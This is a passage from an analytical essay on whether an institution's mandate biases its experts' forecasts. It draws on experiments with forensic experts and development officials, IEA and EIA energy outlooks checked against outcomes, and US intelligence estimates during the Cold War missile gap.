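Students who play litigants for an afternoon may behave as they think litigants should. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the payments to limit it. A better test would use professionals who think the work is real, and Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) report one in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived them into believing they were consulting for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts rated each offender on two standard risk assessment instruments. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence.

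The deception was necessary because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how Murrie used a simulated case to avoid this "selection effect". In real trials, an expert's testimony might favour the prosecution because the expert is working for it or because it chose an expert who already agreed with it. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes the same point about field studies, which cannot explain the partiality they find because they are not true experiments. Recruitment raises the same difficulty in government agencies. Murrie's design isolates the effect of the assignment on people who were not selected for their views.

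Murrie and colleagues report effect sizes (d) of up to 0.85, where d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that the average expert on the prosecution side gave a higher score than about 80 percent of the experts on the defence side. According to Big Think, the experts scored the same four case files on two instruments each, which makes eight comparisons. The 0.85 figure is the largest of these, and the largest of several noisy estimates usually overstates the true effect.

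The gaps were widest on the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which asks the expert to rate traits such as lack of remorse and superficial charm. They were smaller on the Static-99R, which mostly adds up points for recorded facts such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. This is good evidence that fixed scoring rules leave less room for an employer's interests to affect the result, and one reason to expect less bias from a standard test of an AI model than from an official's general impression of it. But fixed rules constrain only the scoring. Someone still decides which instrument to use and what to report from it, and Murrie's experts made neither choice.

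The experts did not notice the effect in themselves. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores to compare with other people's. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, this did not change the participants' view of their own objectivity. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and named willpower and introspection as remedies. An agency's sincere assurance that its analysts are impartial is therefore weak evidence, even when the analysts are experienced.

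*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026) suggests why a client's identity matters so much. Being hired by one side can make experts feel part of a team, and they may come to emphasise evidence that fits the client's position without realising it. Both can happen even when no money depends on the answer, so an agency could create some bias merely by giving its analysts a side.

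### Officials with the same numbers under different labels

Few experiments have tested serving officials. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. They showed everyone the same table of numbers and randomly varied its labels, but did not assign roles. A fifth of respondents saw figures on whether a skin cream had cured a rash, and the rest saw figures on whether the poorest 40 percent of people had become richer or poorer in places that raised the minimum wage.

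The researchers chose the numbers so that a hasty reader would get the answer wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 patients who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 patients who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. The cream looks good because 200 is more than 80 and more than 100. But 71 percent of its users improved, against 83 percent of the others, so the cream did harm. Getting this right takes a calculation, and people are less likely to do one if they like the first answer they see.

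Sixty-five percent of staff who saw the skin cream labels chose the right conclusion, but only 45 percent of those who saw the minimum wage labels did, which is worse than guessing. Politics may not explain all of this 20-point gap, since the minimum wage story was more complicated and described an observational study instead of an experiment. The gap remained when Banuri and colleagues controlled for how good respondents thought the study was.

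The better evidence of bias is that the errors depended on respondents' views about income inequality. The survey asked them to place themselves on a ten-point scale from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger income differences as an incentive. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage had made the poor poorer, the strongest supporters of equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read the table correctly than people in the middle of the scale. When the data showed the opposite, the strongest supporters of income differences were 7.2 points less likely to do so. These views made no difference to how people read the skin cream table. Economists were more accurate overall, but the political labels reduced their accuracy by about as much as anyone else's.

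Although individuals' errors followed their politics, the staff as a whole did not lean towards the minimum wage. They were right 41 percent of the time when the data favoured it and 48 percent when the data didn't. People with opposite views made opposite mistakes, which can cancel out in an average. In an agency whose staff mostly share one view, the mistakes would add up, so recruitment could turn a modest individual tendency into a bias in the agency's forecasts. The experiment can't test this, because the two organisations have similar missions and their staff performed about equally well. Dercon (2016) warned in a presentation of the results, *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, that they "don't mean that organizations are biased".

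The same survey also tested the effect of wording. Respondents chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people, one with a certain result and the other with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Of those who read that the safe treatment would save 4,000 people, 22 percent chose the gamble, compared with 65 percent of those who read that 8,000 would die. The wordings were not fully equivalent, since the version about saving lives did not mention that the other 8,000 would die, but Banuri and colleagues argue that this should have made the difference smaller. An agency can therefore influence a minister's choice without getting any number wrong, for example by reporting how many factories a programme has saved instead of how many have closed.

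Discussion with a colleague helped with one of these problems. At a retreat, 81 DfID economists answered a paper version of the questions alone in the morning, and the 78 who stayed answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the minimum wage table rose by 12 percent, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the question twice. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording. Banuri and colleagues suspect that it helps when one answer is demonstrably right, because a colleague can point to the calculation. Long-range forecasts can rarely be proved right in this way.

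### When having to justify a forecast helps

Agencies have to explain their forecasts to ministers, committees, auditors and the press, but experiments suggest that accountability does not always reduce bias. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) reviewed the experiments and set out to predict when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied the subject for decades, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People think more critically when they expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they are not under pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

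People who know what their audience thinks can agree with it, and people who have publicly committed to a position can put their effort into defending it. People who can do neither have to anticipate objections from every direction, which makes them look harder at the evidence against their view. Few government forecasters are in this last group. Analysts in an energy ministry usually know that their minister has promised self-sufficiency, and they may have to defend the forecast they published last year.

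Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for a National Research Council volume on intelligence analysis, add that pressure can change which mistakes analysts make without making them any better at the job. For example, if 100 countries are secretly building nuclear weapons and 100 are not, and the evidence about the two groups overlaps, an analyst who minds both kinds of error equally might identify 77 of the builders and wrongly accuse 23 of the others. If superiors punish missed threats much more severely than false alarms, an equally skilled analyst could respond by accusing more countries, catching 93 of the builders but wrongly accusing 50 of the others. The analyst would only have adjusted to the penalties, but the superiors might think that accountability had improved the analysis because it missed 7 threats instead of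 23.

Accountability can also increase accuracy, at least where forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. For ten months the participants gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile test. The researchers randomly assigned them to be accountable for accuracy alone, for the quality of their reasoning alone, or for both equally. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible, the averaged forecasts scored 0.28 for the accuracy group, 0.30 for the group accountable for both, and 0.33 for the reasoning group. The difference between the accuracy and reasoning groups is an effect size of 0.23. The reasoning group was better at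 writing explanations that helped others forecast more accurately.

A comparison group that was not held accountable did much worse, with a Brier score of 0.41, but Chang and colleagues note that it was not well matched with the other groups. Because the Brier score measures accuracy but not the direction of errors, the experiment doesn't show whether accountability removed a bias or only made forecasts sharper. Participants also had a question scored about three times a month, which is more feedback than most technology forecasts can provide.

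*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and finds that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions, but cautions that these findings don't always apply to public administration.

### An afternoon's role and a career

No experiment has randomly assigned a mandate to an agency. In the court case experiments, people held their roles for a few hours at most. The forensic experts believed their client was real, but only for one assignment, and the forecasters in the tournament worked for ten months without a budget or an industry to protect. All the tests of roles also concerned something that already existed, such as a judge's award or an offender's history. The effect of a role might be larger for a technology decades away, where the evidence leaves more room for judgement.

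Years in the role could strengthen or weaken the bias, but experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Babcock and colleagues cite earlier work in which experienced trial lawyers and teachers' contract negotiators also appeared susceptible. They doubt that feedback would cure the bias, because people who keep losing in court can blame the judge. Similarly, an agency whose forecasts keep failing can blame recessions or changes in policy, and may sometimes be right.

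Researchers could get closer to the real situation without reorganising a government. They could send analysts in several agencies the same dossier on a battery technology, with a covering letter that randomly assigned each analyst to write a forecast for an office that promotes the industry, one that warns of foreign competition, or a statistics office. Officials might well take part. When Banuri and colleagues invited DfID staff to complete a survey that took more than half an hour, 72 percent responded, although they were not given the free coffee mug that World Bank staff received.

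## Energy outlooks checked against what happened

For half a century, energy agencies have published projections for specific years, so researchers can check the work of institutions with real budgets and ministers against what happened. One early case almost directly tests the suspicion that supply mandates bias assessments, because the US government promised energy self-sufficiency before asking its own analysts how to achieve it.

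### Project Independence

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States, and the world price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. President Nixon responded in November with Project Independence, a plan to end the country's reliance on foreign energy by 1980. The Federal Energy Administration (FEA), a new agency that also ran the emergency controls on oil prices and supplies, took on the analysis. It delivered its report in November 1974, after Gerald Ford had become president.

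If a supply mandate biases forecasts, the FEA should have overstated domestic production and understated imports. The agency published a range of forecasts for 1977, 1980 and 1985, based on four oil prices between $4 and $15 a barrel and several sets of policy assumptions. In 1985 American refiners paid about $27 for an imported barrel, or $12 to $13 in 1974 dollars, so the $11 case is the fairest one to check. The table compares that case, as the magazine Resources described it at the time, with official US statistics for 1985.

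| | FEA projection at $11 oil | Outcome in 1985 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in energy use, 1972–85 | 2.7% | about 0.4% | +2.3 points |
| Rise in oil production | nearly 50% | about 2% | about +48 points |
| Coal production (tons) | 1.0–1.1 billion | about 0.9 billion | +0.1 to +0.2 billion |
| Oil imports (barrels a day) | about 3 million | 4.3 million net of exports, 5.1 million gross | −1.3 to −2.1 million |

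Oil and coal production fell short of the projections and imports exceeded them, which is consistent with the suspicion. The country pumped about 4 million fewer barrels of oil a day than projected. Imports exceeded their projection by at most half that amount, because Americans used much less energy than the FEA expected. Energy use grew by about 5 percent between 1972 and 1985, compared with 41 percent at the expected rate of 2.7 percent a year.

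Past growth in energy use explains the error in demand better than the supply mandate does, since high demand makes self-sufficiency look harder to reach. Energy use had grown by more than 4.5 percent a year in the five years before 1972, and the FEA already expected a sharp slowdown. Even its conservation option, with new standards for products and buildings, brought growth down only to 2.0 percent a year.

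The error in production has a more specific explanation. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, described in its *Review Of The 1974 Project Independence Evaluation System* (1976) how the FEA collected its production figures. The FEA asked a task force for each fuel how much the country could produce at various prices, assuming no constraints on production, rather than how much it would produce. The task forces also listed the workers, equipment and materials that each level of output would need, but the FEA added up these requirements only after its model had reached a solution, so a shortage of drilling equipment couldn't lower the projected output. The oil and gas task forces relied on a model from the National Petroleum Council, a group of industry representatives who advised the Interior Department. Most of the nuclear figures came from the Atomic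 Energy Commission, which was responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear power.

An honest analyst will usually give a higher answer to "how much could we produce?" than to "how much will we produce?". The first question had a technical purpose, because the model needed an estimate of available supply before matching it to demand. But it also suited an agency looking for routes to self-sufficiency, and the results could come out high without anyone deliberately inflating a number. GAO listed the method for estimating oil and gas supply first among the model's major problems.

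The FEA's forecast was also wrong partly because it assumed price controls on oil would end in 1975. They lasted until 1981, which gave companies less reason to drill. But even after the controls ended and drilling reached record levels, output in 1985 was barely above that of 1974.

The FEA projected that natural gas production would fall by some 30 percent by 1985 if federal price controls remained, and rise by at least 10 percent if they were removed. The administration had campaigned against the controls for years, and when the projection appeared, Resources wondered how free the figures were from bias for or against regulation. In 1978 Congress began to lift the controls in stages. Production in 1985 was about 20 percent below its 1974 level, closer to the pessimistic figure. Because the policy was a mixture of the two cases, the outcome can't be used to judge whether the FEA had exaggerated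 the benefit of deregulation.

The effect of political pressure is clearer in the goal than in the numbers. According to Resources, federal officials could refer openly to more practical targets only after Nixon had left office. The FEA then dropped the 1980 deadline, adopted 1985 as its target year and wrote of "security" instead of independence. One would expect an order's influence to end when the person who gave it leaves. In the preface to its 1976 outlook, the FEA wrote that the 1974 report was the basis for the president's national energy goals, so in this case a projection shaped the target.

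The Federal Energy Administration published unwelcome forecasts despite its mandate. Its *National energy outlook*, published in February 1976, projected oil imports of 5.9 million barrels a day in 1985. The projection fell to between 1 and 2 million with faster production and more conservation, and rose to 13.5 million if the government held domestic prices low. Time noted that none of the seven scenarios led to complete independence and suggested that Project Independence might be "Mission Impossible". The 5.9 million projection was 0.8 to 1.6 million too high, whereas the 1974 projection had been too low. Two forecasts are too few to establish a bias, but an agency trying to flatter the goal of energy independence would have been unlikely to double its estimate of imports in fifteen months.

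### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The options in the FEA's 1974 report included sharing emergency measures with other countries through an International Energy Program. That same month sixteen industrial countries, nearly all of them oil importers, founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris to run the program. The agency still does this work, and in March 2026, after the Iran war had cut off the Strait of Hormuz, it coordinated the release of 400 million barrels from emergency stocks (Delgado and Arasu 2026, *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'*, Associated Press). The IEA now has more than 30 members, and governments and investors far beyond those countries use its annual *World Energy Outlook* as a guide.

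Officials whose job is to prevent oil shortages have more to fear from underestimating oil demand than from overestimating it, so one would expect their projections to be too high. Many critics expect a broader bias, in which an agency that has always dealt with oil, gas, coal and nuclear companies overrates those industries and underrates newcomers such as solar power.

Sven Teske made this charge in detail in a review of the outlooks from 2000 to 2020 for the University of Technology Sydney. He found that the IEA had overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations and factories. It had underestimated renewable energy, and it left out offshore wind until that was already supplying a lot of electricity. He saw signs of a consistent bias towards futures that cause the least disruption to the fossil fuel industry,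 even in scenarios that the IEA designed to meet a climate goal. Those scenarios start from the goal, so cautious assumptions about future policy can't explain their choice of technologies.

A comparison of capacity figures for 2017 shows how large the errors could be. Capacity is the most power that plants can produce at one time, measured in gigawatts (GW).

| | IEA projection for 2017 | Outcome | Error | Error in favour of incumbents |
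|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | about 85 GW | about 400 GW | −315 GW | +315 GW |
| Nuclear | 470 GW | just under 360 GW | +110 GW | +110 GW |
| Mean signed error | | | −102.5 GW | +212.5 GW |

The last column counts an error as positive if it makes the established industry look stronger. Both errors are positive by this measure, and they average about 212 GW. The ordinary mean signed error is misleading here because the overestimate of one technology partly cancels the underestimate of the other.

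The solar projection must come from an edition no later than 2011, since the world passed 85 GW of solar capacity during 2012. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant, after which Japan stopped its reactors and Germany began to close its own. If the edition is older than that, much of the error in its nuclear projection came from a single event that no energy agency foresaw. The size of the error also depends on whether idle Japanese reactors are counted, since nuclear capacity in 2017 was about 390 GW with them and under 360 GW without them.

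The table also makes the solar error look more important than it was for electricity supply. Solar panels produce on average about an eighth of their capacity, because of night and cloud, while nuclear plants produce about four-fifths of theirs. The missing 315 GW of solar would have supplied about 40 GW on average, and the surplus 110 GW of nuclear nearly 90 GW. Measured in electricity, the nuclear error was therefore about twice as large, although critics concentrate on solar.

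### The reply that scenarios are not forecasts

The IEA's standard answer is that the outlook contains several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast" (IEA, *World Energy Outlook 2025*, 2025). On this view, a scenario has not failed when a government later adopts a new subsidy for solar panels that the scenario left out.

That answer is weaker because journalists often treat the scenarios as forecasts. Delgado and Arasu wrote that the IEA "forecasts" how much oil will pass through the Strait of Hormuz in 2030 and 2035, and the Associated Press gave part of their article the subheading "Flagship report forecasts energy future". Governments and companies also base plans on the central scenario, so it is fair to score it as a forecast after allowing for assumptions that proved wrong.

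That allowance accounts for some of the solar error. The EIA, whose own outlooks have the same problem, explains that it assumed tax credits for wind and solar projects would expire on schedule. Congress repeatedly extended the credits, and builders put up more wind and solar plants than projected. Forecasters who assume that policy won't change will underestimate renewables as long as governments keep adding support for them.

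Errors about costs are harder to excuse. The IEA estimates that solar and battery costs have each fallen by 90 percent since 2010 and wind costs by 70 percent, according to *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (Evans and Nam, 2025), an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief. Subsidies contributed by paying for larger factories, but solar costs had already been falling for decades. A projection that solar costs will soon level off therefore involves a judgement about technology that a disclaimer about policy doesn't cover.

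Low projections may also have discouraged investors in panel factories and so slowed the growth of solar power. If so, the projections would have been even further off had investors not seen them.

### Forecasters with other missions

Loyalty to established fuels does not explain the IEA's errors well, because forecasters without that loyalty mostly did no better. In a set of 26 global energy scenarios from various organisations, all failed to allow fully for the development of solar technology and for plausible upper levels of its growth. The IEA's scenarios were among the more conservative, so its mission may have added to an error that nearly everyone made.

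The EIA is a useful comparison because it is a statistical agency whose forecasts no other official has to approve. Critics complained so often about its renewable figures that it reviewed them in *Wind and Solar Data and Projections from the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2016). They said it consistently underestimated new wind and solar capacity, failed to count many rooftop panels and used outdated costs. An infographic from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, compares the EIA's projections of the renewable share of US electricity in 2020 with the actual share, which was about 20 percent. The projections, made between 1979 and 2015, ranged from 8.1 to 15.6 percent, so every one was too low, by about 4 to 12 percentage points. According to ASME, the most enthusiastic supporters of wind and solar power in past decades expected the change to come too fast.

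So the EIA shares the IEA's best-known error. Its errors on other fuels can be used to test whether the cause is a bias towards established fuels or a cautious method that relies on the recent past. The outcomes below are from the EIA's own March 2026 review.

| What the EIA projected | Expected error if biased towards established fuels | Expected error if the recent past guides the projection | Actual error |
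|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar generation | too low | too low | too low |
| Oil and gas production | too high | too low | too low |
| Coal use | too high | too high | too high |
| Total energy use | too high | too high | too high |
| Nuclear generation | too high | close | close |

The cautious method fits all five rows, while bias toward established fuels fits three. Oil and gas are the strongest evidence against bias, because an agency that favored those fuels would not have missed their biggest boom in decades. From about 2008, American companies learned to extract both from shale, a dense rock, by drilling sideways and fracturing it with high-pressure fluid. Output rose so fast that it exceeded the EIA's projections in nearly all its cases. In some years, gas production was higher even than in a special case that assumed unusually large resources and rapid technical progress.

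The third column is easy to fill in afterwards, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. Slow growth after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic also affected several rows at once. But the oil and gas row is strong evidence against a general bias towards established fuels at the EIA, and it weakens the case for inferring bias at the IEA from low solar projections.

Academic modellers also underestimated solar power. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, collects scenarios from research teams around the world. These teams have no oil supply to protect, and many study how to phase out fossil fuels. Yet solar technology was already cheaper than the IPCC's models assumed, according to Aarhus University's announcement of a study by its researchers and others.

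Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021), in *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*, made the widest comparison by type of institution. They collected 1,550 scenarios, 1,360 of them from the IPCC's reports, and labelled each with general features such as the type of organisation behind it, the model used and the policy assumptions. They used a statistical learning method to find which features were associated with high or low projections of solar capacity. The highest projections for 2050 were about a hundred times the lowest, and these general features accounted for a large part of the spread, even without the scenarios' assumptions about solar panel prices.

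That finding is consistent with a mandate effect but does not establish one. Organisations of the same kind tend to use the same kind of model, so the method can't separate the influence of the organisation from that of its software. The figures are also projections for 2050, so they can show that institutions disagree but not which of them is wrong. The pattern also runs against the usual suspicion, because the IPCC scenarios consistently had less solar power and higher costs than the others. Jaxa-Rozen told pv magazine (2021) that the teams behind the IPCC scenarios had designed them mainly to study climate policy and paid less attention to individual technologies, so detailed modelling of solar power was fairly recent. This is an effect of purpose on content, like the differences in time horizon between agencies, and it doesn't require a preference for any fuel.

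### The United States and the Current Policies Scenario

From 2025 the IEA faced strong pressure from the opposite direction. Until 2020 its outlooks included a Current Policies Scenario, which counts only measures already in law or in force. The IEA then dropped it, explaining that it was "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing in the circumstances of the time. By then readers took the Stated Policies Scenario as central. It adds plans that governments have firmly developed but not yet enacted, and under it demand for oil, gas and coal would soon stop growing.

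Officials in Donald Trump's second administration objected to this, and some Republicans said the early peaks had discouraged investment in fossil fuels. The United States, which provides 14 percent of the IEA's budget, threatened to leave. In November 2025 the agency restored the Current Policies Scenario. Evans and Nam attribute its return to American pressure and note that it appears first in both the chapters and the data tables. In this scenario oil demand reaches 113 million barrels a day in 2050, about 11 percent above the present level, and gas demand rises by 31 percent.

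American critics had called the missing scenario "business as usual". The IEA rejected that name in an article before it published the scenario, because solar panels and electric cars are already spreading and would continue to spread under business as usual. To make oil demand rise for decades, the IEA had to assume more than a halt to new laws. For example, it assumed that electric cars' share of sales in India and the United States would never rise above its present low level. Such assumptions repeat the mistake that led earlier outlooks to underestimate solar power, so critics of the agency's surrender have good reason to distrust the new scenario as a forecast, whatever its motive.

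The pressure changed the choice of scenarios much more than it changed the Stated Policies figures. The 2025 edition projected about 6 percent more coal use and about 7 percent more gas demand in 2030 than the 2024 edition did. Projected oil demand was the same in 2030 but 5 percent higher in 2050. The peak in gas demand moved from before 2030 to 2035. Some of these changes were needed because the United States had withdrawn climate policies, which an agency modelling stated policies has to take into account. Nobody outside the agency can say how much of the rest came from pressure. The IEA also kept its scenario for reaching net zero emissions in 2050 as one of its main scenarios in both editions.

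The following year, the war with Iran set off what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history, which gave the agency its own reason to reconsider the future of oil. Its next outlook appeared on 19 November 2026. According to Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, the main scenarios changed little. The IEA kept the Current Policies Scenario, which has its own chapter, *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026). But it also added a case in which governments respond more strongly to the crisis and demand for oil and gas falls more steeply. The IEA would have had little reason to publish that case if it had simply given in to an oil-producing funder.

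### The opposite charge, and coal

Others welcomed the return of the Current Policies Scenario because they thought the IEA's earlier outlooks had leaned towards climate goals. The National Center for Energy Analytics, whose director, Mark Mills, has long been sceptical of a rapid move away from fossil fuels, wrote that recent scenarios had rested on aspirations and promises and had become "increasingly disconnected from observed outcomes". The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, objected that the IEA had replaced the scenario in 2020 with one that assumes governments keep all their climate pledges.

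This complaint mixes up two IEA scenarios. Only the pledges scenario assumes that governments will meet every target. Stated Policies counts targets only as far as markets, infrastructure and finance make them credible. The IEA used its own judgement to decide what was credible, though, and that judgement could lean towards climate goals.

In 2020 the IEA wrote that prevailing policies pointed to a "structural" decline in world coal demand. But in 2025 it reported that coal demand had grown 50 percent more since 2019 than demand for natural gas, the next fastest growing fossil fuel. The critics are right about coal, since the IEA erred in the direction they expected and opposite to the one Teske described.

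But a forecaster who leaned towards climate goals should also have been too high on solar power, and solar power kept exceeding expectations. In 2024 alone, builders installed more solar capacity than the whole world had in 2017. Neither a bias towards climate goals nor a bias towards established fuels predicts forecasts that are too low on both coal and solar. This suggests a third explanation, that the IEA underestimated how much electricity China and other Asian countries would want. Coal demand had also been flat for several years and fell in the pandemic year, so a cautious method would have made the same error in 2020.

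A change in the IEA's mandate might have offered a better test of the mandate's influence. In March 2022 ministers from the member countries made support for net zero emissions one of the agency's guiding principles, and that autumn's outlook was the first in which the Stated Policies scenario showed coal, oil and gas each reaching a peak. But Russia had invaded Ukraine a month before the ministers met, and the price of gas had soared. The IEA attributed the new projections to the crisis. Mandate changes often coincide with crises, as this one did, and the timing alone cannot show whether the crisis or the new mandate was responsible.

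### Exporters and importers

OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, is a natural counterpart to the IEA because its members sell much of the oil that the IEA's members buy. OPEC also publishes a yearly outlook. In 2025 it expected the world to use about 123 million barrels of oil a day in 2050. The IEA's figures for 2050 were 113 million under current policies and about 97 million under stated policies.

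The order is what the organisations' interests would suggest. Exporters want investors to keep financing oil fields, and importers would rather need less oil. Part of the gap, a few million barrels, arises because OPEC counts biofuels as oil and the IEA doesn't. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, is part of a yearly effort to remove such differences. It adjusts 15 scenarios from eight organisations so that they can be compared, because the originals use different units, regions and assumptions. The policy assumptions still differ, and nobody can yet check a figure for 2050 against the outcome.

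Short-term forecasts can already be scored. At the start of 2024, OPEC expected world oil demand to grow that year by about 2.2 million barrels a day, and the IEA expected about 1.2 million. The IEA later put the increase at a little under 1 million, and OPEC put it at about 1.5 million. By either count, OPEC's forecast was too high and had the larger error, while the IEA's was slightly too high by its own count and slightly too low by OPEC's. One year proves little, but the two organisations disagreed even about how much oil the world had already used. When forecasters also measure the outcomes, a bias in the measurement can hide a bias in the forecast.

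In 1974 the United States helped found the IEA as a large importer that feared embargoes. Shale production has since made it a net exporter of petroleum, a change that EIA acknowledges came faster than its analysts projected. The US government now has some of the same reasons as OPEC's members to want high projections of oil demand, while most other IEA members still import nearly all their oil. The IEA's legal task has not changed. If its oil figures move towards OPEC's in the coming years without new evidence about demand, the changed interests of the United States, its largest funder, would be the first explanation to examine.

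## Intelligence estimates checked against opened archives

Intelligence agencies publish far less than energy agencies, but historians can use their old files to compare forecasts that agencies with different clients and budgets made about the same weapon on the same day, from much the same evidence. Energy outlooks don't allow this comparison. The forecasts appear together in National Intelligence Estimates, in which the US intelligence agencies write a joint judgement and an agency that disagrees can put its own figure in a footnote. For Soviet weapons, historians can also check the figures against the number that existed.

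### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if they ran a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Politicians and journalists argued about this "missile gap" for the next four years.

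In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection about the missile gap, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 Soviet missiles to an earlier scare about bombers. In the mid-1950s, Air Force analysts assumed that a Moscow factory built its Bison bombers in batches of ten, and the agencies forecast 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers. They found endings such as 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but never 15 to 19, which meant the factory built in batches of five and produced about half as many bombers as assumed. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence then applied the same figure to missiles.

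The services' budgets depended on estimates of the Soviet ICBM force. The Air Force ran the American bomber and ICBM programmes, and a large Soviet force would have justified spending more on both, leaving less for the Army and Navy. The CIA bought no weapons, but its analysts wanted a part in military estimates, which the rules then left mainly to the services. If these interests shaped the estimates, the Air Force's figures should have been the highest and the Army's and Navy's the lowest. The table shows the forecasts and counts of Soviet ICBM launchers, using the joint range where an agency recorded no figure of its own.

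| Date of estimate | Launchers in | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | about 140 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
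| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 250 | 91 |

The actual numbers are from an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

The forecasts fall in the order that the services' interests predict, but nearly all were far too high. In the February 1960 estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, reprinted in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 was 136 launchers above the actual number, whereas only 45 separated the Army and Navy from the Air Force. The agencies had seen the Soviets repeatedly test their first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed that they would deploy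 it widely. But it was a huge, awkward rocket whose super-cooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Soviet leaders built a handful and waited for a better one, while their premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production. Ignorance explains most of this shared error, though the agencies' common duty to warn may also have raised all their forecasts.

The gap between the services' forecasts grew after they pooled their evidence. In early 1960 the Air Force had a list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, ordered the agencies to settle their differences, and a joint working group reviewed about 95 locations. It confirmed only the known test range and rated four others as possible. In the next estimate the Army and Navy cut their forecast for mid-1961 from 140 launchers to 50, while the Air Force raised its own from 185 to 200. Since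 the services now had the same evidence, the remaining explanations for the 150-launcher gap were differences in mandate, staff and method.

Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret the failure to find missile sites, and the shortage of facts left ample room for motivated reasoning. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief argued that the lack of known sites was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to overestimates. CIA analysts estimated that 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. The Air Force believed that the search had missed the sites. It held that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and worked out how many missiles that would take.

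Bird and Bird conclude that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. Parkinson and Potter likewise write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate served each service's short-term interests. But all four worked for the CIA, which won the dispute and gained a larger role in military analysis partly as a result.

Budgets may not explain all of the estimates. The Army was developing an anti-missile system, Nike Zeus, and the Navy was building submarines that a strike on American airfields could not reach. A large Soviet force would have strengthened the case for both, so a critic could have predicted high figures from these services too. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet in June 1961 its intelligence office put the Soviet force at 75 to 125 launchers, above the CIA's figure. This may be partly because the CIA had moved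 from estimating what the Soviets could build, as earlier estimates had done, to what they probably would build, while State wanted the larger figure for what they could build included as well. The Federal Energy Administration's production forecasts were too high for a similar reason.

Air Force officers may also have sincerely feared underestimating the threat, since Soviet missiles would have struck their bases first. By the quantile formula, the effect of such caution should shrink as knowledge improves, but it shrank only partly. The Air Force's ICBM forecast for mid-1963 was 3.5 times the Army's and Navy's in August 1960, and still 2.5 times the middle of the joint range in September 1961. The Air Force also gave higher estimates for other weapons. In the February 1960 estimate, the Army forecast 75 heavy bombers for mid-1964, the joint view was 120 and the Air Force forecast 200. For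 medium-range missiles, the Air Force assumed one launcher per missile, which implied about 510 launchers in mid-1961. The others forecast 250, and the later count was 250 to 300.

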